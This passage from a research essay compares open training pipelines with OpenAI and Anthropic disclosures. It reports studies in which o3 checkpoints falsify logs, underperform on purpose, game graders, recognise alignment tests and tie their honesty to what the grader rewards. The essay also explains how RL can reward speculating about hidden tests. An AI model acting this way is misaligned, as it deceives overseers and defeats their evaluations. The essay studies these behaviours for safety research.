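| Safety | 83.6 | 69.0 | 82.7 | 63.6 |

Across all 16 ability tests in the comparison, Olmo averages 75.9 and Qwen3 32B averages 75.1. Without IFBench, Qwen3 leads by about a point. IFBench measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and about 30% of Olmo's reinforcement-learning prompts trained that skill. The two models are roughly level overall, but Olmo is clearly behind on science and logic.

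Olmo is far from the frontier on harder tasks. LLMBase's *ai2 Models* lists results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. It scored 0% on both Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests command-line work, and τ²-Bench, which tests conversations that require tools. Opper's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* lists the same scores. Artificial Analysis's overall index is less useful here because LLMBase gives Olmo 13.9, while Opper gives 7.1 from an earlier version.

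The zeros may partly reflect a lack of practice. Ettinger and colleagues added tool-use examples to the Instruct version's SFT data but list none for Think. Either way, this model is a poor subject for studying whether a capable agent cheats on a long task, because it can't do such tasks.

Other fully open models now come much closer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on the model family from Abu Dhabi, reports that its 375-billion-parameter model scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of agents, which is higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and close to GPT-5.6 Luna. These are the developer's own figures, and beating one GPT-5.6 variant on one test doesn't make the model equal to OpenAI's strongest. It trails most in expert science, including on Humanity's Last Exam.

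According to the technical report, the team released 380 checkpoints covering every training stage, 68 of them for the largest model. That model uses only about 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of them. Running it therefore takes less computation than its size suggests, although it needs far more memory.

### Comparing the recipes

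According to CNA, OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the data or techniques behind their models. The last column therefore includes only what they have described in safety research and in system cards, the reports developers publish about new models.

| | Olmo 3 Think 32B | K2-Horizon 375B | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 billion parameters | 375 billion, about 23.6 billion active per token | Unpublished for their flagship models |
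| SFT | First stage of post-training, on responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Last stage, on demonstrations aimed at remaining weaknesses | Data unpublished |
| Preference training | DPO on responses from two Qwen3 models | None in the overview of its training | Current methods unpublished |
| Reinforcement learning | Maths, code, instructions and chat, without tools | Five domains, with tools, search and simulated users | Long training on capabilities, at least for OpenAI's o3 |
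| Safety training | Examples mixed into SFT and DPO | Safety tests before release | A separate phase after capabilities training for o3 |

The SFT data is one of the clearest differences. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated most of Olmo 3 Think's maths, code and instruction-following responses, and DeepSeek R1 generated the chat and safety ones. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out responses that mentioned other developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. But a filter for particular content can't remove a general habit, such as the flattery that Yang and colleagues suspect frontier models pass on through synthetic data. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to copy, and if it uses its own earlier models, any inherited habits come from its own training.

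Imitation also has limits at this size. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, Olmo got worse. Olmo improved when they instead used the same model's responses as the preferred side of DPO pairs and much weaker responses as the rejected side. In the Interconnects post announcing Olmo 3, Nathan Lambert, one of its developers, describes DPO as cheap, stable and easy to iterate on, "despite its critics".

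The usual alternative to DPO is reinforcement learning with a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons between responses to score new ones. As in RLVR, the language model trains on its own responses, and it may discover kinds of responses that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers can't find these by reading the data in advance, because the model generates them during training. Olmo 3 has a limited version of this risk, because another language model scores its answers in the general-chat part of reinforcement learning.

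### What longer reinforcement learning can teach

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen habits that the reward doesn't mention. Olmo 3's method samples a group of $G$ attempts at each prompt and weights attempt $i$ by

$$
A_i = r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,
$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Attempts with a positive weight become more likely, and attempts with a negative weight become less likely.

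Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding problem, and four pass the hidden tests. The average reward is 0.5, and subtracting it from each reward gives every success a weight of 0.5 and every failure a weight of −0.5. In four of the attempts, the model speculated about what the hidden tests would check, and three of those passed. The weights of these four add up to 1.0, and those of the other four add up to −1.0. Training therefore encourages the speculation, even though only working code was rewarded. Olmo's training could do this too, since it includes code graded by automated tests. The effect should be larger when tasks are long and there is more to gain from working out how the grader behaves.

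The length of the reinforcement learning stage can matter a great deal. Olmo 3 Think 32B was trained for 750 steps, and the team continued the same run to 2,300 steps to make Olmo 3.1. The model's safety score was 64.8 after SFT, 65.3 after DPO, 68.8 after 750 steps and 83.6 after 2,300. Ettinger and colleagues write that most scores outside maths, reasoning and instruction following barely changed over the extra steps, but the safety score rose by 14.8 points. None of the four training domains was safety, so the cause isn't clear. The judge used for general chat may have given careful answers higher scores, or the model may have become better at following the instructions in the safety tests. A study that stopped at the first release would have missed most of the rise. The team stopped at 2,300 steps because it ran out of computing resources, while performance was still improving.

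K2-Horizon's reinforcement learning looks more like preparation for work as an agent. In each of five domains, including search and tool use, the model acts in a setting such as a sandbox (an isolated computer environment), and a verifier scores the result. The team trained a separate expert for each domain from the same checkpoint, merged their weights into one model, and then ran SFT on 330 billion tokens, more than seven times as many as in one of Olmo 3 32B's SFT runs.

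The smaller K2-Horizon models are evidence that size can change the effect of similar training. The 3.7B and 7B models went through much the same stages as the largest one, but long agentic training made them prone to repetitive loops, so the team added a short preference stage to fix this. At 0.9B, reinforcement learning on maths caused entropy collapse, in which a model's responses lose nearly all their variety. The team had to alternate between maths and coding, and it replaced the final SFT stage with distillation from several teachers.

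These differences make the family useful for testing whether results carry over. Four of the models, from 3.7B to 36B, were pretrained on the same 22 trillion tokens of text. A researcher could measure a behaviour at each stage of the 7B model, then check whether it changes at the same stages in the 375B model. Rerunning a stage would be less exact than with Olmo. For midtraining and post-training, the team offers pipelines for regenerating the data, so a new run would probably use similar but not identical examples.

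### OpenAI's tests of o3 during training

OpenAI has measured its own models at points in training that outsiders can't access. In 2025, it studied checkpoints of the reasoning model o3 with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The checkpoints came from a part of reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. OpenAI describes the result in more detail in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026).

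On alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3's written reasoning recognised that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment tasks. On tests of difficult engineering work, the share stayed at zero. A broader measure, which the researchers call metagaming, rose on both kinds of test. It covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

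Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In one test, the model has to record readings that exceed a required limit, and the researchers check whether it falsifies the log. Metagaming rose steadily on this test while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. In another test, signs of evaluation awareness rose over training when the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, but not when they told it that scoring below the threshold would. So the rise in evaluation awareness depended on the model having something to gain from a low score.

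This is still a comparison of checkpoints, with the same limits as the Olmo comparisons. OpenAI says newer runs show similar increases, but its post gives no figures for them. To find out which tasks caused the increase, the company would have to rerun the stage without some of them.

In Olmo 3, by contrast, most of the talk about tests probably came from SFT responses that DeepSeek R1 wrote, and it increased further during reinforcement learning. Filtering the SFT data might therefore reduce it in Olmo, but wouldn't address an increase like o3's. A researcher who studied only Olmo could correctly identify the cause in that model but recommend a fix that wouldn't work for another.

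OpenAI also compared the checkpoint from late in the run with the o3 that it released:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint (%) | Metagaming, released model (%) | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint (%) | Misaligned actions, released model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1 | 58.3 | Not given | Not given |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| Log falsification | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |

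The last row shows why access to a finished commercial model isn't enough. Someone who ran the log test on the released o3 would see almost no metagaming or falsified logs, and no sign that both had been common before safety training. The researchers don't yet know whether o3 began to behave well for better reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about graders.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

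Since a model may not write down such reasoning, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured it another way. They took several o3 checkpoints from a capabilities-focused run and fine-tuned two copies of each on synthetic documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style, such as list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list), and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. They then compared how often each copy used the style, $f$:

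$$
\text{grader gap}=\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f).
$$

$G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the developer prefers its opposite. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would produce a negative gap.

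The gap grew between the early and late checkpoints. A later checkpoint might learn better from new documents, which would enlarge the gap without any change in the model's preferences. To check this, the researchers also measured the gap when other authorities conflicted, such as the user and the developer. Those gaps stayed small and comparatively flat, so the increase was mostly specific to graders.

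The measurement was repeated with honesty in place of coding style. One set of documents described graders that reward finishing a task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. In a test where the model has to promise not to use a tool that it needs, the early checkpoint behaved similarly after training on either set. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. This is more worrying than the coding style result because the model might behave honestly only while it believes that its honesty is being graded.

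Some parts of the study used open-weight models, which other researchers could test too. On list comprehensions, gpt-oss-120b's average gap rose from 33 points to 86 after Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained it to cheat its graders. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training. Because the ordinary gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33, a positive gap by itself isn't a sign of unusual training, so the method is most informative when it compares versions of one model.

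### Anthropic's snapshots

For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic (2026) tested several snapshots from different points in training and the final release candidate to track how abilities relevant to catastrophic risks developed. Some snapshots had gone through broad safety training, and others were "helpful-only" versions without safeguards or other training against harmful answers.

A helpful-only version of a model is close to what an outsider might build by rerunning post-training without the safety data. It shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Outside researchers could also use training snapshots to measure how much safety training changed the model's other behaviour, but they can't download the snapshots or the helpful-only versions.

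Højmark and colleagues cite two later system cards. In about 5% of the reinforcement-learning episodes that Anthropic sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader. During training, Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this could affect what it did. Both results fit the trend in o3, but neither measures whether the model follows its grader against other people's wishes.

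Outsiders can't verify most of this. OpenAI has published descriptions of its alignment tests and excerpts from the model's reasoning, so other researchers can judge whether the tests are sensible. But they can't ask the checkpoints new questions, run a different monitor over them, or repeat the training with a change. The engineering tests in the o3 study are also internal.

If a company tests many snapshots and uses the scores to adjust training or decide what to release, the released model will tend to pass those tests. It might pass because its behaviour has improved, or because the process favoured a model that recognises the tests. Independent researchers could tell which explanation is right by giving the same snapshots tests that the company had never used.

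### Which findings are likely to carry over

The argument for studying small open pipelines is strongest for the effects of training data. If a grader prefers a competent answer to a refusal, DPO on the resulting pairs can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. This mechanism does not require a frontier model. Bhalla and colleagues saw safety fall during DPO in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A company that trains on similar pairs has reason to look for the same problem in its own models.

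It is unknown whether frontier developers train on similar preference pairs, so any conclusion about their models depends on the assumption that they do. A rerun of OLMo 2 can show that certain preference data makes a model more harmful under one recipe, but not that such data explains harmful answers from Claude. The rerun is also direct evidence about many other models, because developers such as SmolLM3's reuse public data.

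Small pipelines are also useful for testing research methods. If a probe or a forecast fails on a 7B model whose training data is public, researchers have reason to doubt it on a larger model, where they have less information to check it against. Success on the small model is weaker evidence that the method will work on a larger one, which may represent the same behaviour differently.

These pipelines are least reliable for studying behaviour that depends on ability or on long reinforcement learning. To underperform on purpose, a model has to recognise that a high score will have bad consequences for it, work out which answers would lower the score, and choose them. A model that can't do one of these steps will pass a test for deliberate underperformance whatever its training has taught it. Finding no deliberate underperformance in a 1B model is therefore almost no evidence about o3. Small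 pipelines also give similarly weak evidence about whether an intervention on pretraining data, such as Tice and colleagues' alignment documents, survives months of training on difficult agentic tasks.

Finding a behaviour in a small model is much more informative than failing to find it. If Olmo 3 began to follow its grader against its developer's wishes after 2,300 steps on maths, code and chat, that would show the behaviour doesn't require frontier-scale training. The rate in Olmo would still be a poor estimate of the rate in a commercial model, because even within o3 the rates varied greatly between tests and between checkpoints.

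Researchers can test some of these questions directly on larger open models. They could measure the grader gap in K2-Horizon's 375B model before and after its agentic training, using two fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. If the gap rose, it would be less likely that o3's increase came from something peculiar to OpenAI's training. The five domain experts all started from the same checkpoint, so if the team released each expert's checkpoint, researchers could also see whether training on search, tool use or another domain raised the gap most.
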